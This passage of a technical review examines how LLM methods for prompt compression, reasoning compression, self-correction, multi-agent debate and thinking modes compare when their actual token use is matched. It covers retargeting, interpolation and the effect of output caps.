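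Zhao and colleagues don't report the achieved token counts, so readers can't check how close "about the same" was, but the table allows a rough estimate of how much a mismatch would matter. LLMLingua-2 lost 5.1 points on LongBench when the share of text kept fell from 50% to 20%, or about 0.17 points per percentage point. At that rate, it would have needed to keep nearly 8 percentage points more text to match DAC at 0.5. A small mismatch wouldn't explain DAC's lead, but an error as large as the one Kummer and colleagues measured for the original LLMLingua could.

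The study has no error bars either. The researchers chose DAC's weighting using three of the 12 LongBench tasks in the final test. That could have favoured DAC, although it led LLMLingua-2 by only 0.1 points on those three tasks at 0.5.

### Requests for shorter reasoning

Reasoning compressors shorten the reasoning trace. The simplest way is to ask for a shorter trace in the prompt, while hard truncation imposes a token cap. TokenSkip deletes the less important tokens from full traces at several ratios, then trains the model on the shortened traces, each labelled with its ratio. At test time, the user supplies a ratio and the model generates a new trace. TokenSkip deletes no tokens at this stage, so the model may not reach the requested ratio.

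Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, report requested and achieved ratios side by side. Their method, ASCoT, also corrects doubtful steps in the shortened traces before training. On GSM8K, the open model Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.2% without compression. These are its results when asked to remove half of its reasoning:

| Method | Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 11% | 83.7% |
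| Truncation | 51% | 7.0% |
| ASCoT | 45% | 79.5% |

Prompting appears to beat ASCoT by 4.2 points, but it hardly compressed the reasoning traces. When the prompt asked for a 10% cut, the traces grew by 6%.

In *Towards Efficient Large Language Reasoning Models via Extreme-Ratio Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) call their comparison "matched-ratio", but only the requested ratios were the same. They asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to remove 40% of its reasoning on GSM8K. Prompting removed 12%, TokenSkip 16%, truncation 20% and their own method, Extra-CoT, 27%. On MATH-500, TokenSkip removed 9% when asked for 20% and 10% when asked for 40%. The paper reports all the achieved ratios.

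Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CtrlCoT*, group their results under high, medium and low compression. In the high group on MATH-500, the open model Qwen2.5-7B scored as follows:

| Method | Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 11% | 71.0% |
| Truncation | 24% | 46.0% |
| TokenSkip | 43% | 50.4% |
| CtrlCoT | 61% | 58.0% |

CtrlCoT beat TokenSkip with fewer tokens, so the difference in length can't explain its lead unless longer traces hurt accuracy. The comparison with prompting is harder to interpret. Prompting nearly matched the uncompressed model's 71.2% but compressed so little that Fan and colleagues dropped it from their later comparisons. Their headline claim of a 7.6-point lead over the "strongest baseline" refers to TokenSkip. They acknowledge that actual lengths can differ from the requested budget.

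### Retargeting and interpolation

In an invented example, a tester asks two prompt compressors, C and D, to keep 50% of the text. D keeps 50%, but C keeps 60%.

| Invented results | Asked to keep | Kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50% | 60% | 74% |
| D | 50% | 50% | 72% |
| C, retargeted | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| D, second run | 70% | 70% | 78% |

In the first two rows, C leads D by 2 points. To retarget C, the tester lowers the requested ratio until C actually keeps 50%, which here requires a request of 40%. C then scores 70%, 2 points behind D.

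The other repair is to interpolate, which needs scores for D on either side of C's 60%. If D scores s₁ when it keeps k₁ and s₂ when it keeps k₂, a straight line estimates its score at k:

s(k) = s₁ + (k − k₁)/(k₂ − k₁) × (s₂ − s₁)

For D at 60%, this gives 72 + (10/20) × 6 = 75%, so D is ahead by 1 point. The two repairs give different leads because they compare the methods at different lengths, 50% and 60%.

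Interpolation also works on published results if the paper reports token counts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, prompting scored 83.7% with 189 tokens. ASCoT scored 85.1% with 170 tokens and 86.1% with 198, so interpolation gives it about 85.8% with 189. ASCoT is 2 points ahead at equal length, although it was 4 points behind in the table that compared the methods at the same requested ratio.

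Tang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. When asked to remove half the tokens, Extra-CoT scored 89.4% with 189 tokens and TokenSkip scored 86.0% with 151. Interpolating TokenSkip's accuracy to 189 tokens gives about 88.5%, which cuts Extra-CoT's lead from 3.4 points to 0.9. At a requested reduction of 40%, the same correction eliminates Extra-CoT's 2-point lead. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-1.7B, the correction instead widens Extra-CoT's lead from 20 points to 26, because at a requested reduction of 60% Extra-CoT used 920 tokens and TokenSkip used 1,259.

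The 66-point gap between Qwen3-4B and LLMLingua-2 as compressors also shrinks when both keep the same share of the prompt. Qwen3-4B kept 46%. LLMLingua-2 scored 13% when it kept 32% of the prompt and 54% when it kept half, so by interpolation it would score about 45% if it kept 46%, leaving a gap of about 22 points.

Zakazov and colleagues favoured methods that kept at most 3 percentage points more of the text than requested. This excludes the worst cases, but the remaining difference can still affect accuracy. Between those two LLMLingua-2 results, accuracy rises by about 2.3 points for each extra percentage point of text, so a method at the limit could gain about 7 points.

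Retargeting needs no assumption about the shape of the curve, but it requires extra runs and works only if the method responds to its setting. For their TL;DR study, Li and colleagues ran a competing method, L1, with the same token budget as their own results, then with budgets 20% lower and 20% higher. L1's average length fell by 5% with the lower budget and rose by 3% with the higher one. The lower budget gave the closest match, with L1 averaging 2,906 tokens and their own method 2,891. At that budget, L1 scored 75.9% and their method scored 74.8%.

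A tester can also modify the competing method. *Selection-p* (2024) found a large discrepancy between LLMLingua's requested and actual compression ratios, and used only LLMLingua's token-deletion step in the main comparison. This makes the length easier to control but leaves out the part of LLMLingua that divides the budget among the instructions, examples and question.

Interpolation takes less compute, but a straight line is inaccurate where scores drop suddenly, and it can't be used for lengths outside the tested range. CtrlCoT's longest MATH-500 traces on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 429 tokens and prompting's shortest averaged 514, so we can't tell from the published figures which is better at equal length.

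Methods with the same average prompt length can still differ in how they distribute tokens across prompts. *LLMLingua-2* (2024) let the ratio vary between samples while holding the overall ratio fixed, and scores rose by 4.4% at a compression factor of 7 and by 4.5% at a factor of 5. A method can be allowed to use more tokens on difficult prompts if the user pays for total tokens, but not if each prompt has a strict limit.

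### When equal token counts are not equal

Two methods can keep the same number of tokens but use different amounts of memory. Eviction and prompt compression leave fewer cache entries, while quantization stores each number in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. In theory, 512 tokens at 4 bits take the same memory as 128 tokens at 16 bits.

*More Tokens, Lower Precision* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared keeping fewer tokens at higher precision with keeping more at lower precision, using Llama-3-8B and SnapKV to choose the tokens. On LongBench, 128 tokens at 16 bits scored 35.7, while 512 tokens at 4 bits scored 39.7 with about the same memory. Comparing both precisions at 512 tokens would have put 4-bit storage slightly behind, at 39.7 against 40.3, without accounting for its needing only about a quarter of the memory. At 2 bits the score fell to 20.2.

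The nominal number of bits per value understates the memory a quantized cache uses. The popular quantization method KIVI stores two extra numbers for every group of 32 values to recover the originals, which adds about 25% to the stored cache according to *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026). In *Mask-Guided KV Cache Eviction in Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026), moving from 16-bit to 4-bit storage cut memory by a factor of 2.48 instead of 4 and lowered the MATH-500 score by 0.6 points. A fair memory comparison therefore has to count bytes. It should also include the compressor's memory, since Kummer and colleagues found that the original LLMLingua needs 12.5 to 16.5 gigabytes to run.

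Token counts are also hard to compare across model families, because each family has its own tokenizer. Roberts and colleagues ran ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. On most kinds, the number of characters per token differed by 20% to 50% between the highest and lowest tokenizers, and on digits and emojis it differed by 100%. In *Switchcraft* (2026), which compares models on tool-calling tasks, Qwen-3.5-9B's tokenizer produced about twice as many input tokens as the GPT models' from the same prompts. The same cap on input tokens would therefore have allowed Qwen about half as much text.

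The differences can be much smaller on ordinary reasoning. *OckBench* (2025) applied several tokenizers to one model's complete outputs, and the totals varied by at most 10%. Counting all texts with a single tokenizer, as Kummer and colleagues did, makes the amounts of text comparable, but a provider still bills by its own tokenizer's count.

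## Self-correction and debate against repeated sampling at equal token cost

A model that criticizes and rewrites its answer three times generates several times as many tokens as a model that answers once, and extra tokens often raise accuracy however the model uses them. The simplest way to use them is self-consistency, which samples more answers and takes a majority vote. A fair test of self-correction or debate therefore compares it with self-consistency when both actually use the same number of tokens.

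### What each method makes the model write

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning once and then answers. Plan-and-Solve also takes one call but asks for a plan first. Four better-known methods need several calls:

- Self-Refine: the model answers, criticizes its answer and writes an improved one. Three rounds of criticism and rewriting take seven calls.
- Reflexion: the model answers and then states whether its answer is correct. If it says no, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries again. Three retries take up to ten calls.
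- Best-of-N with self-selection: the model generates N answers and then picks the one it considers most likely to be correct. With N = 8, this takes nine calls.
- Multi-agent debate: several copies of the model answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. A majority vote decides. Three agents with two rounds of revision take nine calls.

### The budget argument in 2024

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) argued that the reported gains from self-correction and debate came mostly from their larger budgets. They allowed each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, counting input and output. Self-consistency could draw 20 samples, while a debate with six agents and three rounds used 18 calls. With models of the time such as GPT-3.5, self-consistency matched or beat debate and Reflexion on all five datasets.

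Their explanation was that self-consistency keeps the answers independent. Suppose each answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and all wrong answers agree. A majority vote among three answers is then right 65% of the time, and a vote among nine is right 73% of the time. If the chance is 0.4, the same votes are right only 35% and 27% of the time, so voting helps only on questions where the right answer is the most likely one. In a debate, the agents' answers became less varied with each round, which can let a shared mistake spread.

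Tree of Thoughts, which has the model rate partial solutions and drop the weak ones, was an exception. On the number puzzle Game of 24, it beat self-consistency by a wide margin with GPT-4 but lost to it with GPT-3.5.

The study used 100 questions per dataset and reported no error bars. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) estimates that with 100 questions, differences below roughly ten points can't be distinguished from noise. Methods under a shared token cap can also use different numbers of tokens.

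### Building the sampling curve

Mirzaei repeated the comparison in July 2026 with paired questions, confidence intervals and corrections for multiple testing. The study tested small open Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of GSM8K and MATH-500.

The number of tokens self-consistency uses depends on how many samples the user chooses. Mirzaei therefore generated a pool of 16 answers per question and used it to estimate accuracy at eight sample sizes from 1 to 16. For a sample size of six, the program drew six of the 16 answers at random, took the most frequent one and added up the lengths of all six. It did this 200 times and averaged the results. Because the answers are independent, six drawn from the pool can be used in place of six new ones. Separate runs at all eight sizes would have needed 52 answers per question.

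The averages form a curve of accuracy against generated tokens. Mirzaei then counted the tokens each method generated per question across all its calls, and compared the method's accuracy with the curve at the same number of tokens.

On the 7B model, for example, Self-Refine used 1,374 tokens per GSM8K question, enough for nearly five single samples at about 285 tokens each. Interpolating between four and six samples on the repeated-sampling curve gives 92.3% at that budget, 3.6 points above Self-Refine's 88.7%. The true curve bends slightly above the straight line between those points, so the interpolation slightly favours Self-Refine.

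### The 36 comparisons

Mirzaei counted seven methods, including a variant of Reflexion that always retries. All seven ran on the two smaller models and four of them on the 7B model, for a total of 36 comparisons. These are the results for the 3B model on GSM8K:

| Method | Tokens | Accuracy | Sampling at equal cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 295 | 83.3% | 84.4% | −1.1 |
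| Plan-and-Solve | 328 | 82.7% | 84.4% | −1.7 |
| Reflexion | 712 | 84.0% | 85.4% | −1.4 |
| Self-Refine | 1,436 | 83.3% | 88.1% | −4.7 |
| Reflexion, forced retries | 1,956 | 83.3% | 88.6% | −5.3 |
| Best-of-N | 2,404 | 84.0% | 88.9% | −4.9 |
| Debate | 2,681 | 86.7% | 89.0% | −2.3 |

Debate shows most clearly how a method can look better because it uses more tokens. It beat a single chain of thought by 2.0 to 3.4 points in all four settings where Mirzaei tested it. With the same number of tokens, self-consistency scored 2.3 to 5.6 points higher than debate, although none of these gaps was significant after correction. A paper that reported only the comparison with a single chain of thought could present debate as an improvement.

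Self-Refine used about five to six times as many tokens as a single chain of thought, but its accuracy was the same in five of the six settings and 2.6 points lower in the sixth.

No method was reliably ahead of self-consistency in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method was reliably behind after Holm's correction within each model and benchmark: four with forced Reflexion, three with Self-Refine and three with Best-of-N. When Mirzaei corrected across all 36 comparisons at once, two deficits remained significant, both on MATH-500. Best-of-N was 14.1 points behind at 3B, and forced Reflexion was 10.1 points behind at 7B.

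The direction of the results was more consistent than the number of significant ones suggests. Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and Best-of-N, which all make the model assess or rewrite its own output, fell below the curve in all 18 of their comparisons. Mirzaei chose that grouping after seeing some of the results. A grouping fixed in advance, with debate instead of Best-of-N, also fell below the curve in all 16 of its comparisons.

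With 150 questions, the study could typically detect differences of five to six points, so it doesn't rule out small benefits. For debate at 3B on GSM8K, the interval runs from 6.5 points behind to 1.7 points ahead.

### Choosing an answer or counting votes

Best-of-N allows a cleaner test because its eight answers can also be put to a majority vote, which changes only the final step.

| Model | GSM8K, model chooses | GSM8K, majority vote | MATH-500, model chooses | MATH-500, majority vote |
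|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Counting beat choosing by 8.0 and 11.3 points at 1.5B. At 7B the differences were only 2.0 and 1.3 points, and neither was significant. Mirzaei's claim that the penalty "shrinks steadily" with size holds on GSM8K, but on MATH-500 the penalty grew to 17.3 points at 3B before almost disappearing at 7B.

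The smallest model often chose badly because of the order of the candidates, picking the first one about three quarters of the time. Larger models mostly chose the majority answer. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model's choice differed from the majority answer on 30 of 150 questions, and the 7B model's differed on 8.

The model's choice of answer would beat counting votes only if it were right in more than half of the disagreements where exactly one of the two answers is correct. At 7B, it was right in 20% of those cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. The published percentages work out to just 11 such questions, of which the model got three right, so they are weak evidence for Mirzaei's interpretation that larger models only learn to agree with the vote.

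Rewriting did not reliably improve the same model at 7B. Self-Refine and forced Reflexion still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below self-consistency, and all four differences were significant within their settings.

### The retry that never ran

On the 1.5B model, Reflexion never retried because the model labeled all 300 of its answers correct, even though most of its MATH-500 answers were wrong. Reflexion therefore amounted to a single chain of thought plus a short self-assessment. On GSM8K, it used 323 tokens per question and scored 3.9 points above the sampling curve, the best result of any method in that setting.

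When Mirzaei forced the retries, the score fell from 74.0% to 71.3% and token use rose to 1,197, putting the method 5.0 points below the curve. On the 3B model, ordinary Reflexion retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions. A table reporting only accuracy would have omitted the retry rates and token use. A differently worded judging prompt might also lead the small model to reject its own answers more often.

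The two greedy runs on the 1.5B model also gave different scores on GSM8K, 74.0% for Reflexion and 72.0% for plain chain of thought, a difference of three questions. Without retries, Reflexion should have given the same answers as chain of thought, and Mirzaei doesn't explain why it didn't. Mirzaei assumes that greedy runs repeat exactly, but rounding differences, which Luo and colleagues suspected in their attention comparison, could account for the gap.

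### What equal output tokens leave unequal

Mirzaei capped every call at 1,024 tokens, which cut off many long MATH-500 solutions. Methods that return a single answer lost 10% or more of their answers this way. Best-of-N and debate lost well under 1%, because some of their samples usually finished.

Mirzaei therefore repeated the MATH-500 analysis using only the questions that every method and every baseline sample had finished, which left 84 to 109 of the 150, depending on the model. Two methods then scored significantly higher than self-consistency, Plan-and-Solve by 8.5 points at 3B and Best-of-N by 2.7 points at 7B. These questions are easier than average, so this isn't clearly the better test. Still, the main finding that no method reliably beats sampling depends partly on the cap.

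Temperature could explain the result for Plan-and-Solve. Plan-and-Solve, chain of thought, Self-Refine and Reflexion all used greedy decoding. Self-consistency sampled at a temperature of 0.7. On MATH-500 with a 3B model, one greedy answer scored 5.7 points higher than one sampled answer. In the other five settings, the difference was at most 3.2 points and not significant.

The study counts only generated tokens, which favours methods that reread a lot of text. In Best-of-N, the model reads all eight solutions before choosing one, so it read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote. In self-consistency, the model reads only the question each time, and the ratio was 0.22 to 0.37. When Mirzaei counted both input and output, Best-of-N's deficit on MATH-500 with the 3B model grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Mirzaei hadn't stored enough data to recount the other methods, but debate, Self-Refine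 and Reflexion also reread earlier text.

Counting every input token at full price can overstate the cost of repeated sampling. Wang and colleagues note that a provider may charge for the question only once when a user requests several samples together. The model can also generate the samples in parallel, while Self-Refine has to finish each round before starting the next.

Two errors initially favoured Best-of-N. The server rejected 151 requests because the eight solutions were too long for the judging prompt, which removed hard questions. For the 1.5B model, chain of thought scored 67.9% on the 78 MATH-500 questions that remained and 47.3% on all 150. The analysis program also scored Best-of-N by majority vote instead of the model's choice, which placed it slightly above the sampling curve. Mirzaei fixed both errors before reporting the final results.

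Mirzaei ran each sampled method only once, so the intervals show how results might vary with other questions but not with other random seeds. *ReasonBENCH* tests ten reasoning strategies over repeated runs and finds that variation between runs is often large enough to change how the strategies rank.

Mathematics also suits self-consistency because a program can easily tell whether two answers match. Essays rarely match word for word, so there is no majority to count. Self-Refine was designed largely for open-ended writing, where criticism can improve a text in many small ways, and Mirzaei doesn't claim that Self-Refine fails there.

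### The cost of reading other agents' text

In *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026), reading and writing draw on the same token window. If n agents debate with a window of W tokens each, every agent has this much room left to reason:

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

Here q is the length of the question, c is a small fixed overhead, and m is the length of one other agent's message. With a window of 3,200 tokens and messages of 320, an agent in a group of eight reads 2,240 tokens from the others, leaving fewer than 960 for its own reasoning. With a window of 2,000, it would have none left.

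Adding agents also provides less information than adding independent votes would, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions. If the correlation between two agents' results is ρ, then n agents are equivalent to n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent votes. Nguyen and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.35 for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. At that correlation, sixteen agents are equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and adding more can never raise this above about 2.9. The same correlation helps explain why self-consistency curves flatten.

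One study compared self-consistency with debate using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on four reasoning tasks, at seven window sizes and seven group sizes, for a total of 980 combinations. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of them. In a paired test, self-consistency was significantly better in 57% of combinations and debate in 0.5%.

Self-consistency's lead over debate depended heavily on the size of the window. At 1,200 tokens, it averaged 42 points, or 13.7 after excluding cases where debate had almost no room left to reason. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the gap was below one point at 6,000 tokens and stayed within noise up to 32,000. The theory predicts a penalty for larger groups only if reading reduces the room for reasoning.

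Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether agents answer more accurately after reading another agent's answer. They gave each agent 2,048 tokens for reasoning, whether or not it had an answer to read. Reading lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 2.0 points on GSM8K and 3.8 on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, but raised Falcon3-7B's by 2.3 and 4.1. Whether reading helps therefore depends on the model, and most of debate's advantage over a single answer seems to come from the final vote.

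*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) identifies conformity as a problem with debate. In teams of ten copies of a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model, agents adopted the majority answer in up to 85.5% of cases. Letting each agent correct itself in isolation gave better accuracy than debate for the number of tokens used.

### One agent or several with the same thinking budget

Debate is one of several ways to divide a problem among agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts. Tran and Kiela capped total reasoning tokens, not counting prompts and final answers. The single agent received the whole budget, while the agents in a team shared it.

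The table shows average accuracy over two benchmarks and four models: Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the sequential design, agents work through the steps of a plan and pass their results on.

| Cap on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
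| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's lead with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. A message that one agent writes from its context can't contain more information about the right answer than the context does, so an ideal reader would do at least as well with the full context as with only the message. But real models aren't ideal readers. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, the sequential team beat the single agent.

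Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, was an exception to the average results. On MuSiQue, the harder benchmark, debate with this model scored 3.0 to 5.1 points above the standard single agent at every cap from 500 tokens up, although the differences were within the margin of error.

Tran and Kiela gave each method the same token cap, but the methods used different amounts of it. With a cap of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly 220 to 290 reasoning tokens as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a sequential team. The single agent's lead there is more impressive because it used about half as many reasoning tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, part of debate's lead could come from using more of the budget. This is hard to check because Google's interface reports reasoning tokens only approximately.

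Nguyen and colleagues got a different result when they gave a single agent up to 8,192 tokens. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.9% alone and 93.7% in a debate. The single agent stopped after about 275 tokens, so it left most of that budget unused. Self-consistency matched debate's gain without any messages between agents. Tran and Kiela didn't test a majority vote; in their ensemble, a judge picked the answer.

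*PACE* (2026) pools 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies and finds that they scored 2.6 points lower on average than each study's reference baseline. One study supplied 180 of the configurations and had the worst average. *PACE* could obtain cost ratios from only one of the nine studies, so the pooled figure isn't an equal-cost result. *PACE* also reports that the multi-agent systems of Wunderlich and colleagues scored 2.0 points higher on average than self-consistency, but compute wasn't matched in that comparison either.

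### Evidence that revision and verification can help

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Mirzaei. They tested five open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2, on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Each model either generated three, six or nine separate solutions or improved one solution over the same number of steps. The sequential method, which took a weighted vote over all its steps, scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. Its largest lead was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six sequential steps and 30.0% with six parallel solutions.

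The models are much larger than Mirzaei's, which could explain why revision worked better. Voting over all the steps also still counts a correct early answer, whereas Self-Refine returns only the last rewrite.

But this study matches compute by capping each solution or step at 4,096 tokens, and the cap may have hurt the parallel version more. Qwen3-235B's parallel score on AIME 2024 didn't rise with more solutions. It was 43.3% with three and 40.0% with six or nine. If 4,096 tokens were too few for many problems, parallel solutions would have ended without an answer to vote on, while the next sequential step could continue an unfinished attempt. Most differences on GPQA Diamond were much smaller, under five points for every model except the two Qwen3 models.

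The comparison also leaves out input tokens. If all six steps use their full 4,096 tokens and each step rereads the output of all earlier steps, the sequential version rereads 61,440 tokens in addition to the 24,576 it writes.

Training can make a model better at judging answers. Mirzaei cites *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, a 2025 paper in which a 7B model trained to check its own solutions beat majority voting. Mirzaei's 7B model, without this training, only matched majority voting, so the training probably made the difference. Mirzaei also cites studies which found that selecting answers with a separate trained reward model often fails to beat a vote. A count of tokens per question leaves out the compute used for training, so a full comparison would have to spread that compute over all the questions the model later answers.

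### Larger models and longer tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models on tasks with tools, such as web browsing and software engineering, while keeping prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. The effect of using several agents ranged from a relative gain of 80.8% on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, to a loss of 70.0% on planning, where each step depends on the last. They estimated that using several agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks.

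Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested that rule on simulated customer service, with GPT-5 nano and mini, two small Gemini 3-series models and open Qwen3.5 models. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, because each call resends the conversation and the company's policy. A limit on total tokens would have mainly counted the team's rereading, so they limited its generated tokens instead. The team could use up to four times the single agent's 75th-percentile usage, a limit that no single-agent conversation exceeded in the calibration runs.

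The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and service that passed the basic validity checks, and tied in the other. Much of this was due to the token limit, which up to 68% of the team's conversations reached. When Yang and Shi removed the limit for the three combinations where the single agent was weakest, the team at best matched the single agent, with 5.5 times the tokens.

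A design fault weakens the result. The agent that planned the work couldn't see the descriptions of the tools, and only a quarter of its orders to change a customer's record were carried out exactly as written. A fix raised that share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with it. Their results therefore apply only to this team of agents, and a better-designed team might do better.

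*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) compares automatically designed teams of agents with self-consistency. According to Yang and Shi's summary, most of the teams scored lower than a vote among five samples while costing up to ten times as much, except on a set of very hard mathematics problems.

None of these studies covers the flagship models of late 2026, which can use far larger budgets both serially and in parallel. Repeating Mirzaei's test on them for mathematics would take little compute. A researcher would generate one pool of answers, have the model choose one, and count how often its choice is correct when it differs from the majority answer.

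## What an output cap does to models that reason before answering

Token caps cut off many MATH-500 solutions in Mirzaei's study, and they can do more harm to reasoning models, which answer only after a long trace. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss by running Qwen3-8B on all of GSM8K with its reasoning trace turned on and with it turned off. Both modes used greedy decoding and had the same cap on total output.

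| Token cap | Thinking off | Thinking on | Average tokens, off | Average tokens, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50.8% | 3.0% | 113 | 128 |
| 256 | 87.5% | 18.0% | 146 | 255 |
| 512 | 93.1% | 56.9% | 152 | 460 |

Thinking caught up only at a cap of about 2,048 tokens, where it used an average of 744 tokens per question, compared with 153 with thinking off. The gap doesn't depend on greedy decoding. In a smaller test at a temperature of 0.7 and a cap of 256 tokens, the score was 62% with thinking off and 5% with thinking on.

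The exact size of the gap is less certain. In another run, the score with thinking on was 65.2% at 512 tokens instead of 56.9%, which would reduce the gap from 36 points to 28. The paper distinguishes the two runs by their random seeds, but greedy decoding makes no random draws, so something else must have differed. The runs may have used different rules for extracting answers, since the researchers used two.

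### Accuracy when the model finishes and when it doesn't

Every response either finishes or gets cut off, so the overall accuracy is a weighted average of two accuracies. Let F be the share of responses that finish under a given cap, p the accuracy of those responses, and q the accuracy of the ones that the cap cuts off. Then:

accuracy = F × p + (1 − F) × q

With thinking on and a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% of responses finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the unfinished responses, 31.8% were correct. Weighting each accuracy by its share of responses gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%, the observed score. This match isn't evidence for a theory, because the calculation holds for any set of responses, but the breakdown shows that almost all of the loss comes from unfinished responses.

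Easy questions need shorter traces, so they are overrepresented among the responses that finish. Thinking would therefore not necessarily score 99% if every response could finish. On MATH-500 with a cap of 2,048 tokens, accuracy with thinking on was 81% on the easiest of five difficulty levels and 22% on the hardest.

An unfinished response can be scored as correct if the scoring program takes the last number in the text when it finds no marked answer, because models often reach the right number and then keep checking it. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where Qwen3-8B worked out that 51 + 67 − 1 = 117, the correct answer to an AIME problem, then wrote "answer is 11" and hit its cap of 8,192 tokens before the last digit. But a last-number rule would have returned 11, and the paper's own scoring program found no answer.

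How researchers treat unfinished responses can therefore matter as much as the cap. If Nie and colleagues had marked them all wrong, q would be zero and the same responses would have scored 0.374 × 99.0%, or 37%, instead of 56.9%.

They report that the score falls below 6% without the last-number rule, and conclude that the rule favoured thinking and so made their measured gap an underestimate. But more than a third of the responses finished and nearly all of those were right, so a score below 6% means that most finished responses also lacked a marked answer. With thinking off at 256 tokens, only 0.6% of responses contained an explicit final-answer marker, so the rule probably helped that mode too.

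### The crossover cap

The crossover cap is the cap at which both modes score the same. Write a for the accuracy with thinking off. Setting the two scores equal and solving for F gives the share of traces that must finish:

F × p + (1 − F) × q = a

F = (a − q) / (p − q)

With the values measured at 512 tokens, F = (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8) = 0.91. If unfinished responses count as wrong, F = 93.1 / 99.0 = 0.94. Thinking therefore matches non-thinking accuracy when the cap lets 91% to 94% of traces finish. About 93% of Qwen3-8B's traces finished within 2,048 tokens, which agrees with the observed crossover.

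The median trace was about 540 tokens long, so a cap near that length would cut off about half the traces. The crossover depends on the longest tenth of traces.

Predicting accuracy at an untested cap requires assuming that p and q stay constant. When Nie and colleagues made predictions from 20 random pilot samples of 50 GSM8K questions, the typical error was 3.5 points. In their tests on five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language puzzles, values measured at 512 tokens predicted the score at 2,048 to within 0.8 points.

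The assumption failed on MATH-500. Values measured at 1,024 tokens would have predicted about 32% accuracy at 2,048 tokens, but the model scored 44%. The accuracy of unfinished responses rose from 17.8% to 36.5%, since a longer partial trace more often contains the answer. The estimate of p was also useless, because only one of the 500 responses had finished at 1,024 tokens.

The cap at which thinking overtakes not thinking varies widely between tasks. On the BIG-Bench Hard tasks combined, thinking trailed by 33 points at 256 tokens and led by 11 at 2,048. On tracking objects through a series of swaps, the model's score rose from 0.8% to 99.2% between those caps with thinking on, and from 88.8% to 94.8% with it off. At the highest cap, thinking led by 30 points on questions about dates but was still slightly behind on judgements about causes.

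On MATH-500, accuracy was 54.8% with thinking on and 68.4% with thinking off at a cap of 2,048 tokens, and 71.0% with thinking on and 68.6% with thinking off at 4,096. The 2.4-point lead at 4,096 tokens is too small to be reliable with 500 questions. Runs on different graphics cards also varied by 5 to 10 points despite greedy decoding, so the crossover on this benchmark is approximate.

### Larger models or newer ones

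Nie and colleagues also claim that the loss from thinking grows with model size. At 512 tokens on GSM8K, they found these gaps:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 56.9% | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.2% | 15.5% | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.5% | 18.4% | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-32B (120 questions) | 98.3% | 60.0% | 38.3 |

Size is confounded with model generation here. The gap doubled between the 8B and 9B models, which are almost the same size but belong to different generations, and it didn't grow between 9B and 27B. Qwen3-32B has nearly the same gap as Qwen3-8B, despite having four times as many parameters. The newer generation's longer traces explain the pattern better than size does. The median trace was 993 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B and 540 for Qwen3-8B.

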